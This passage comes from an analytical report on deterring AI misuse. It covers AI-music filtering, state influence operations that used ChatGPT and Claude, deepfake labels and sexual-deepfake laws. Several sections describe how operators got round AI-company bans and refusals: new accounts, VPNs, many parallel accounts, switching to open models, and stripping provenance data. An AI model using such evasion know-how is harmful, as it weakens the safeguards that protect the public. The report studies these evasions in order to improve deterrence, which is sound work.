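Many AI tracks evidently find listeners on other services. In October 2026, more than 53,000 people joined Deezer, many bringing playlists from elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of these new users already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% figure shows how widely AI music has spread, though people who switch to Deezer may not be typical. It does not show how well AI music pays, because one track in a large collection earns its maker next to nothing.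 The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) adds that some AI bands draw millions of plays on Spotify, which does not tell listeners how the music was made.

Much like Gmail in 2008, Deezer thus has an accurate filter that covers a small part of the sender's market. The campaign against pirated software came closer to removing the payoff because nearly every sale depended on two card networks. The equivalent in music would be for the services that pay most of the royalties, or the distributors that supply them, to refuse payment for the same fake plays. Deezer has offered its detector to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to help identify AI tracks in its charts.

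## Influence operations after takedown and public exposure

Filtering can hurt spammers and music uploaders because they depend on sales or plays. Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, are often run for a government or client that may keep paying even if hardly anyone reads the posts. Platforms and AI companies respond with takedowns, removing an operation's accounts, sites or content, and often publish a report on who ran it.

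A takedown could make operators give up, force them to spend more time and money, or shrink their audience. Each effect needs separate evidence, because an operator can lose nearly all of their audience and still continue.

### How a takedown works

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. One ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, and their web addresses were registered from France within ten weeks. Anthropic traced them to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency.

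Anthropic then banned the account, set up automatic detection of similar behaviour, and gave other companies lists of the sites and their matching X accounts. It could not remove the sites or the X accounts itself, and it could not establish which customers had paid for the articles.

Careless operators make attribution easier. Claude is not available in Iran, so the users behind three Iranian accounts hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly mentioned to Claude where they were and which state institution they worked for.

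None of this evidence came from a classifier. Knowing that AI wrote a post would reveal little, because ordinary people also post AI text and influence operations also use human-written material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on a supposed research institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. AI use did help expose the institute, but through account tracing, because OpenAI was investigating ChatGPT users in Russia whose posts promoted it.

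At least two of Anthropic's nine cases began with an outside tip. One came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and the other from OpenAI.

### Spamouflage

The Chinese network Spamouflage, which Google calls Dragonbridge, has been active since at least 2019. SecurityWeek's *Google Disrupts More China-Linked Dragonbridge Influence Operations* reports that Google made 50,000 removals from YouTube and its blogging service in 2022, over 65,000 in 2023 and over 10,000 in the first quarter of 2024. The total by then was more than 175,000, so about 50,000 removals must date from before 2022. In *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*, Google described the network as the most prolific influence operator it tracked. Butler (2024) gave it the same rank in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*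 and noted its growing use of AI.

Years of removals had evidently not stopped the network, but the yearly counts do not show whether enforcement was getting better or worse. Suppose a network keeps 1,000 accounts running by replacing each one it loses. If accounts survive a month on average, the platform removes 12,000 a year. If the platform gets faster and accounts survive only a week, it removes 52,000 a year, although the network is no larger. Faster removals may still be worthwhile, because each account has less time to gain followers.

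In August 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. More than two years later, a ChatGPT user with similar links was asking the chatbot to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) connects these reports to Spamouflage through a website that published dissidents' personal information. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere.

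In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The safeguards worked and ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within a few days. In November other accounts were spreading the same images with a more idiomatic version of the campaign's Japanese hashtag.

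People who report to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success, so the user's admissions of failure are more credible than the user's boasts. The user recorded that one unit had published more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments.

### Doppelganger

The Russian campaign Doppelganger imitates the websites of Western newspapers. For years it used the address spiegel.ltd, for example, to pass off its articles as those of the German magazine Der Spiegel. One of its main operators is the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company. Investigators stated in an FBI affidavit, described in Cybersecurity Help's *US seizes 32 domains linked to Russian Doppelganger influence campaign*, that the SDA worked under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration.

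Researchers described the campaign's methods in 2022, and the European Union sanctioned the SDA in July 2023, but its advertising still appeared on Facebook afterwards. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that, after the sanctions, the SDA's advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000. The estimate is based on leaked screenshots of the SDA's advertising account and earlier research.

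The United States sanctioned the company and its head in March 2024, and in September it seized 32 of the campaign's web addresses. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identifies 12 replacement sites that the operators had created within a day. Replacing seized sites seems to have become routine for them. According to DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), when the campaign's central site is seized, the operators keep its name and change the ending, much as a .com site might move to .net.

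A later leak shows that the SDA's client was still giving it work long after the sanctions and seizures. Schemes' *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal report from June 2025 on an effort to spread the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury property abroad. The leaked files also cover vandalism in Germany and France and interference in Armenian elections. *Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, translates a planning file from the same leak that sets out further work against Europe and Armenia.

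### Operators who lost their AI accounts

AI companies can act earlier than social media companies because they may see an operation while its operators are still preparing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including propagandists, fraudsters and hackers. Several operators are known to have continued after a ban or a refused request.

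| Operation | What the AI company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News (Russia) | OpenAI banned it in 2024 | It returned to ChatGPT and also sought other companies' video tools |
| A2Z | OpenAI banned it in 2024 | Anthropic banned an operation linked to the same actor in 2025 |
| Nine—emdash Line (China) | OpenAI banned it in 2025 | Part of its network on X went on posting |
| Campaign against Takaichi (China) | ChatGPT refused to plan it in October 2025 | It went ahead within about two weeks |

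The penalty for these operators was small. Russian and Chinese users already have to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, and a banned user can open a new account or try another company. The operator of a Bangladeshi fake-news network used 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection and usage limits, and Anthropic expects further attempts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some banned or frustrated users had moved to open-source models (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Another Russian network, CopyCop, probably already generates its articles with models it runs itself, according to Recorded Future (2025).

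Exposure changed how some operators worked, in ways that look like restrictive deterrence. After Meta and OpenAI published reports on Stop News, the French agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically. Its operators concentrated on text and on videos with an AI-generated newsreader. A fraud network removed long dashes from its messages, either with ChatGPT or by hand, apparently because many people regard them as a sign of AI.

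These cases prove that bans do not always stop an operator, but not how often bans fail. The companies have not published the share of banned operators who return. Any such figure would be too low, because an operator who returns unnoticed looks the same as one who has given up.

### What a takedown costs the operator

Operators' descriptions of their own work are the best evidence that enforcement makes influence operations harder to run. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a report that users at a Chinese technology company had uploaded to ChatGPT. The users had studied how Facebook detects coordinated accounts, and they planned to keep backup accounts and separate their activities so that Facebook would not connect them. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia ran about a thousand fake X accounts. Its software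 had each new account behave normally for a while before using it, and regularly changed the account's apparent internet address.

All this takes time that operators could otherwise spend on propaganda, but it is less certain that it costs enough to matter. Correctiv's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) explains that the campaign needs thousands of web addresses because Facebook and X block links to the ones they know. At the bulk price of under a dollar each that Levchenko and colleagues found, several thousand addresses would cost a few thousand dollars at most, far less than the $338,000 or more that Meta earned from the SDA's advertisements.

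AI is also making it easier to rebuild after a takedown. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and a new set of sites could presumably publish as many within weeks. Followers are much harder to replace. In one Russian operation, a ChatGPT user generated seven short posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57. Because the posts came from the same prompt, the gap was probably due more to the accounts than to the writing. Removing the larger account would therefore have hurt the operators far more than banning them from ChatGPT.

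### Whether takedowns limit the audience

Most operations that companies report have a tiny audience. Of the more than 57,000 Dragonbridge channels that YouTube disabled in 2023, 80% had no subscribers, and 30% of the network's more than 900,000 videos had no views, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Early removal may have kept the audience small, but so may the quality of the material, much of which was spam without a political message. We can't tell how much the removals contributed without data on how similar channels did when YouTube left them up.

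Doppelganger is a clearer example of an operation that kept going after it lost readers. Its posts on X link to the fake news sites through intermediate addresses. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* reports that these links failed for several months while the operators kept posting them. Nobody has established that a takedown caused the failure, but the episode suggests that cutting off an operation's readers may not discourage the people who run it, at least if they are paid by how much they post.

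Takedowns can do little about propaganda that real media outlets or influential people pass on. On the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's reach from 1 to 6, Anthropic gave most of its cases a 3 or lower. It gave a 4 to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast on a local FM radio station. Anthropic could ban the Russian-speaking user who prepared the scripts, but not the station. FinChannel reports that leaked SDA records also include a claim that the company created a meme about Ukraine's president that Elon Musk shared and that drew 86,000 reshares. Removing the SDA's own accounts would not have removed Musk's post.

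The most successful operation OpenAI has disrupted also relied on other people's outlets. In October 2026 the company banned Russian users who had set up a sham research centre in Latin America. It rated their operation a 5, its first case at that level according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, so the ban took away a writing aid more than their audience. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that campaigns placing stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts.

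Most of these ratings come from the companies that carried out the bans, which also choose which cases to publish. A company looks good if it catches an operation before anyone has seen the results, but outsiders can't check whether the operation would have found an audience. The ratings can also be too high. OpenAI first gave Stop News a 3, partly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI lowered the rating to a 2 after VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to post on those sites without permission.

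### Naming the state behind an operation

Supporters of public attribution argue that it gives others a reason to act. Governments can impose sanctions, editors can stop accepting articles from a fake journalist, and people who unknowingly work for an operation can leave. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Latin American staff of a sham research centre apparently did not know that Russians ran it.

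Publicity may also deter the private firms that sell influence operations. LKM does ordinary advertising work, and the Turkish company had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, so both had legitimate business to lose. Nagin points out that much of the penalty for crime is informal, which should apply more to these firms than to a police unit whose superiors ordered the work. Anthropic named the firms only in September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether either will change its behaviour.

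The main argument against relying on attribution is that a government has little reason to be ashamed of an operation it ordered. It can deny the accusation and keep paying the sanctioned company. A contractor might even cite a foreign government's denunciation to its client as proof of success. Operators also learn from detailed reports which mistakes gave them away. When a government hires an outside firm, investigators may identify the firm but never learn who paid it, as happened with LKM.

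The best-known campaigns support the sceptics' view. Chinese police units were still running large operations more than two years after Meta's attribution, and the SDA kept operating after two rounds of sanctions. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes a third case, a group of websites that republish Russian state media. VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to a company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in 2025, but the network was still active in March 2026.

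These histories show that naming a state does not reliably stop its influence operations, but they have no comparison group. The war in Ukraine matters a great deal to Russia, which might have spent even more on propaganda if nobody had exposed the SDA. Researchers also write more about campaigns that persist than about those whose operators quit after exposure.

An AI company could get better evidence by banning every operation it finds, as usual, but choosing at random which ones to name publicly at once and which to name six months later. It could then compare how many operators in each group tried to return during those six months. Newspapers and the public would learn of some operations later, and with a few dozen cases a year the trial could detect only a large effect. It would also miss any government that decided not to start an operation for fear of exposure. Such a government would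 be deterred in the fullest sense, but it would leave no accounts for the company to remove and count.

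## Deepfakes: labels for viewers and penalties for makers

Some influence operations use deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that AI has made or altered to show people doing or saying things they never did. Political campaigns, fraudsters and schoolchildren make them too. A platform can label a deepfake to warn viewers, and a court can punish its maker if the police identify them.

A label carries no penalty, so it can deter only by reducing what the maker gains. For that to happen, the platform has to apply the label, viewers have to notice and believe it, and the fake then has to influence them less. Makers also have to expect this and decide that the fake is no longer worth making. As with a platform that blocks misused items, the gain falls from b to (1 − q) × b, where q is now the share of the fake's effect that labelling removes.

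### How many fakes get a label

Platforms recognise much AI content from data that the generator attaches to the file. The news site Indicator tested how well this works in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

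Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, attributes some of the missed labels to incompatible formats. Meta's generator records an image's AI origin in a field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently do not.

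Both audits probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive fakes. The second used only tools from large companies that have promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that attaches no data, or remove the data by taking a screenshot.

In political advertising, the maker usually has to add the label. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 164 American political ads made at least partly with AI by early September 2026, and 69% of them did not disclose it. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the project's count had reached 220 videos by 11 October, with spending of more than $137 million, and that over 70% had no disclosure. Spending later reached $187 million, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting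 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The project had found less than $50,000 in spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns.

The true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher still, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers and could easily have missed undisclosed ads with realistic images. In an October poll (Rafferty, 2026, *Scripps News poll*), 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, a figure that excludes anyone who had not realized they were fooled.

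Many of these campaigns broke no rule, as no federal law requires them to disclose their use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. New York requires disclosure. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes a video by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which AI versions of the governor and the mayor of New York City chat in a park. Small text names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor throughout, but nothing mentions AI. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint about his ads in August.

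The maker in that case was known, so the law was more likely to deter him than someone who made a fake anonymously. One ad is not enough to tell how campaigns respond in general. A better test would compare disclosure rates in states with and without such laws, before and after each law took effect.

### Whether viewers notice the label and believe it

Viewers can overlook a label. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each participant a single post with a small banner below the image, and some said they had missed the banner at first. People scrolling through a busy feed would presumably miss it more often.

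Some viewers also notice a warning and reject it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told participants just before a video that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In three experiments, 69%, 82% and 60% of the people who saw this warning and then a deepfake said that the video was fake. Fewer than half of those who said so mentioned the warning as a reason. Most cited something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, which suggests that they trusted their own judgment more than the warning. Viewers will find fewer such flaws as deepfakes improve.

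People seem to accept labels on text more easily. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that 94.6% of people who read a message with an AI label believed that AI had written it. These readers had no visible evidence against the label.

### What a label does to belief and sharing

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label, and the rest had one of several labels. Participants rated how likely they were to share the post or interact with it in other ways. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claim.

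In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that combined a disclosure of AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer to about the 37th percentile.

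The plain AI label had no detectable effect on willingness to share. The estimated reductions, 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced sharing. People share posts because the posts are funny or support their side, and knowing that AI made an image may not change that. The plain label may therefore hardly affect a maker who wants attention.

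Labeling a post as misleading is harder than labeling it as AI-generated, because someone has to make that judgment. Platforms can add an "AI-Generated" label automatically from a file's data, which may be why several have chosen it.

These results come from a survey in which people said what they would do with one post. Most of the public also had little experience of generative AI in 2023. People who now see AI images daily could give a label more attention, or stop noticing it.

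### Whether people discount what they know AI made

To test persuasion directly, Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o write arguments for four little-known policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and gave them to 1,601 Americans. The researchers told roughly a third of the participants that "an expert AI model" had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

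Support rose by almost the same amount with an AI label as with no label. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed about 18% of the persuasive effect. The label made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the messages were or how willing they were to share them.

This is weaker evidence about deepfakes than about AI text. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. Calling the AI an expert may also have given the messages more authority. Of the people who saw no label, 31% already thought AI was the author, which would shrink any difference the labels made. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reached a slightly different result with a news article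 on universal basic income. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

A deepfake is different because it looks like evidence, and evidence should stop persuading viewers once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether it does. In their first two experiments, participants watched what seemed to be secret footage of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw a version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

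The table shows the share of participants who thought the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | | | 53% | 12% |
| Second (275 people) | 86% | 62% | 47% | 10% |
| Third (223 people) | 88% | | 56% | |

In the second experiment, the specific warning reduced the share who thought Carter guilty from 86% to 47%. Since 10% thought him guilty without hearing the confession, the warning removed about half of the video's influence. With fewer than 40 people per group, the true figure could be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters.

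Even among participants who accepted the warning that the video was fake, about half relied on it in each experiment (54%, 45% and 50%).

One explanation is that a vivid confession sticks in the mind even after people learn it is false. Another is that participants treated Carter, who does not exist, as a character in a story, much as film viewers can consider a character guilty while knowing the footage is staged. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this second explanation. People might discount a fake video of a real politician more thoroughly, or less thoroughly if they already dislike him.

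In a study of American and Dutch participants described by PsyPost, fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfake videos of politicians but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. Most of that damage faded on its own within a week. Someone who releases a fake a few days before an election could still benefit, since voters would not have time to forget it.

Stronger wording does not necessarily make a deepfake warning more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested warnings about a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses someone of a crime. Giving viewers additional reasons to distrust the witness did not increase the warning's effect.

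### When labels are missing or wrong

Labelling some fakes may make unlabelled ones more convincing, because viewers may take the absence of a label as a sign that a post is genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues call this risk "implied authenticity". Their experiments could not test for it because, as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out, every image they used was both AI-generated and misleading.

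*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment with a wider range of images. Labels reduced belief in both true and false claims that came with labelled AI images, but made people more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images. A propagandist could exploit this by putting a false caption on an old photograph, which would be displacement from one kind of deception to another.

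A rough calculation shows when partial labelling would benefit makers overall. Let a be the share of fakes that get a label, e the share of its effect that a labelled fake loses, and x the proportion by which an unlabelled fake becomes more influential. Makers as a group gain if

(1 − a) × x > a × e

If platforms label a third of fakes and a label halves a fake's effect, labelling helps makers overall once missing labels increase the effect of unlabelled fakes by more than 25%. If platforms label two-thirds, the increase would have to exceed 100%. Viewers probably read less into a missing label where labels are rare, so the increase may be smaller when only a third are labelled. The experiments don't give the size of the increase, but the calculation suggests that a much smaller one would make labelling help makers at the rates Indicator found in 2025 than at those of LinkedIn and Pinterest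 in 2026.

Wrongly labelling a genuine video as a deepfake can make viewers discount it. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a genuine recording of the actor playing Carter, the share of viewers who thought him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In the third experiment, it fell only from 83% to 79%. Someone caught on camera therefore has a reason to call the recording a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

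General warnings also create doubt. Telling people that deepfakes exist reduced their belief in Carter's guilt but did not make them more likely to think the video they had watched was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against such warnings.

### Whether makers post less

The audits and experiments together give a rough value for q. If a label halves a fake's influence, labelling removes about a third of fakes' total effect on LinkedIn, which labelled 67% of them, and about 7% on Instagram, which labelled 14%. Makers would keep most of their gain on both platforms, so a fake that takes a few minutes to produce will usually still be worth posting.

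Even these figures overstate how well labels work. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning on its own before the video, where it was hard to miss, and makers can prevent many labels by removing the file's metadata. Labels might still deter people who wrongly expect a prominent one on every fake, at least until they try posting a fake.

China has the most ambitious rules. Since 1 September 2025, companies there that generate AI content have had to mark it both visibly and in the file's data. Users must declare AI content, and nobody may remove or forge the marks. Platforms must check for the hidden mark and label a post as AI-generated if they find it. If the mark is missing but the user has declared AI use or the platform detects other signs of it, the platform must label the post as possible or suspected AI content. The EU's AI Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose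 them.

The Chinese rules could deter misuse by making files traceable to users as well as by labelling them. A user may ask an AI company for a file without the visible mark, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone planning to deceive people with that file knows that the company can connect it to them.

No published study seems to have measured whether people in China posted fewer deepfakes after the rules began. Counting labelled posts would not show this, because the count would rise as soon as platforms started labelling, even if people made fewer fakes. The number of unlabelled posts that the authorities remove mainly depends on how hard the authorities look. A better study would run the same classifier over random samples of posts from before and after September 2025, and do the same for similar creators on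 platforms that the rules do not cover.

There is no good evidence from other countries either. AI uploads to Deezer kept growing after it introduced labels, but the service was also filtering those uploads. American campaigns greatly increased their spending on AI ads between 2024 and 2026. Most of the ads had no label, so this shows only that the prospect of having to disclose AI use did not stop campaigns from using it.

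A platform could settle much of this by running its own trial. It could label the AI posts of a randomly chosen half of creators for three months, leave the other half's harmless AI posts unlabelled, and compare how much AI content each group went on to post. It would have to label dangerous fakes in both groups, so the trial would provide better evidence on ordinary AI posts than on deliberate deception.

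### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake can harm its victim even if every viewer knows that it is fake. The victim is humiliated because other people are looking at a sexual image with her face, and a label doesn't change that. Some makers advertise the images as AI-generated. The remaining ways to deter misuse are to remove the images quickly and to punish the people who make or share them.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is genuine or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

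The removal duty, a form of filtering, could deter makers who want a large audience over a long period. It should have less effect on a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate, because the whole class may have seen the image by the end of the day. The 48-hour period also starts only when the victim finds out about the image and asks the platform to remove it. Critics add that the short deadline may lead platforms to remove lawful material without checking it properly.

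The act makes it a crime to publish an image or threaten to publish it, but not to make one and keep it. South Korea went further in September 2024, when its parliament made it a crime to possess, buy or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $23,000 at the time). It also raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven, and stopped requiring prosecutors to prove intent to distribute them.

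### More cases, more arrests and less offending

South Korean police recorded 156 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. They arrested 682 people for these offences in 2024, of whom 548 were teenagers. The almost sevenfold rise in recorded cases from 2023 to 2024 does not by itself show that deterrence failed, because the count depends on how many people report the offence as well as on how many commit it. If victims had reported 3% of offences in 2023 and 20% in 2024, the count would have risen just as much with no increase in offending.

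The timing suggests that reporting did change. Police recorded 297 cases in the first seven months of 2024, or about 42 a month. In late August, news broke that members of Telegram groups were sharing fake sexual images of students, teachers and soldiers, and police began a special crackdown. They recorded 905 cases in the last five months of the year, or 181 a month. The surge began before parliament passed the new law, so the law did not start it. Many victims probably first learned from the news that such images of them might exist.

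South Korea's state-run support centre for victims of digital sex crimes also recorded a rise in cases of faked or edited images, from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024. Its count rose threefold, while the police count rose nearly sevenfold. If more offending had caused both increases, they would probably be similar in size. The gap suggests that victims became more willing to go to the police or that the police took more of them seriously. But publicity will have brought more people to the support centre too, and the centre may not have had the staff to help everyone.

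In the twelve months from November 2024, after the law had passed, police recorded 1,553 cases, or about 129 a month. That was down from 181 a month, but still three times the rate of early 2024. We can't tell from these numbers whether the law deterred offenders. The fall may reflect less offending, or less news coverage and a smaller backlog of old images for victims to discover. The police may also have found more offenders because they were looking for them.

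As evidence, arrests have the same weakness. They show that police can trace some makers, which is necessary for a credible threat. But they do not establish the chance of being caught, because nobody knows how many people made such images. A rise in arrests could mean a higher p1 or only more offenders.

The ages of those arrested also matter for deterrence. South Korea does not criminally punish children under 14, and older teenagers may not have known that making a fake image of a classmate was a crime. A heavier maximum sentence cannot deter teenagers who don't know about it. On Nagin's account, even those who do will respond more to seeing classmates caught than to the extra two years.

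An anonymous survey of pupils, repeated each year with the same questions, would be better evidence than police records. It could ask whether they had made or received a deepfake and whether they thought someone who made one would be caught. Many would lie about having made one, but the trend would still be informative as long as the share who lied stayed about the same. But a new law might frighten more pupils into lying, so the answers about receiving deepfakes would be more useful. Closing the websites that produce the images is a separate approach, and its effect depends on whether their users go elsewhere.

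### Warnings at a decoy website

The best experimental evidence on deterring sexual image abuse comes from *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers set up a fake website offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman, and randomly assigned 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter it to three groups. One group went straight to the landing page, another first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and the third saw the same warning with an animation.

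Of the men who saw no warning, 60% tried to continue to the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who saw the animation. The text therefore reduced attempts by 17 percentage points, or more than a quarter. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error on that reduction is about 10 points either way, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the text and the animation could easily be due to chance.

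This study is much closer to a test of deterrence than the experiments on labels, because it measured what people did when they thought the opportunity was real. But no group saw an unrelated message, and any interruption might make some visitors lose interest. The failed repeat of the warning-banner trial on hacked computers shows how misleading it can be to leave out such a placebo. The men who turned back may also have feared punishment, learned something about the law or felt ashamed, and the results do not separate these reasons.

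Prichard and colleagues counted attempts to enter the site, so their results do not show how many men would have uploaded an image or whether those who turned back went to another site. The trial would be easy to adapt to deepfakes. A company whose image generator already refuses to undress real people could add a legal warning to the refusal for a random half of the users who ask, and an equally long message about something else for the other half. It could then count how many in each group tried again with different wording, though it would not see who moved to another generator.

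Interviews with offenders give a less encouraging picture of warnings. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with people who had viewed sexual images of children. Most had never come across a deterrent message, online or offline. Those who had seen one online closed the page, clicked back or ignored it, and one recalled carrying on after seeing a message about illegal images.

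Everyone in the study had offended, so the interviews could not include anyone whom a warning had stopped. They are therefore compatible with Prichard and colleagues' result, in which 43% of the men who saw the warning text also carried on. Most of those interviewed had never seen a warning, so their offending is weak evidence about whether warnings work.

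## Moving to unmarked models and other tools

A man who turned back from Prichard and colleagues' decoy website may have gone to a real one instead. The researchers could not tell whether he had, and the same problem affects any figure from a single website, company or school.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a chatbot and its maker begins to watermark its text. 400 people keep misusing it, 300 stop misusing AI, and 300 move to a chatbot without a watermark. Misuse of the company's chatbot falls by 60%, but total misuse falls by only 30%. If all 600 people who left had moved to the other chatbot, total misuse would not have fallen, but the company's figures would be the same.

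Displacement also limits what heavier penalties can achieve. Suppose that misusing AI is worth 50 to a student and that she expects to lose 60 if she does it on the watermarked service. If she has no alternative, she abstains. But if an unmarked model with slightly worse output is worth 45 to her, she will switch to it as long as she values the effort of finding it and learning to use it at less than 45. Raising the expected penalty from 60 to 600 doesn't change her decision, because she won't be using the watermarked service. Her university could change it by also catching the output of unmarked models, which classifiers can do, but unevenly. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed most of the abstracts that one open-weight model had rewritten.

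### What crime research leads one to expect

Offenders who find one opportunity blocked do not always take another, though many people assume they do. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention projects. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could have revealed displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefit, in which crime also falls where the project did not operate. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed the amounts to be compared, when crime moved to other places, less of it moved than the project had prevented.

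The 26% is the share of observations with any sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises treating the percentages as a general guide. Evaluators can also find displacement only where they look, so someone who counts burglaries in the next street will miss a burglar who has switched to fraud.

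These findings may not carry over to AI. A burglar who moves to another district has to travel there and learn which houses are empty, while a student can open another chatbot in a few seconds. But diffusion of benefit seems quite likely. A student who hears that "AI text now has a watermark" may assume this applies to every chatbot, and most people cannot check.

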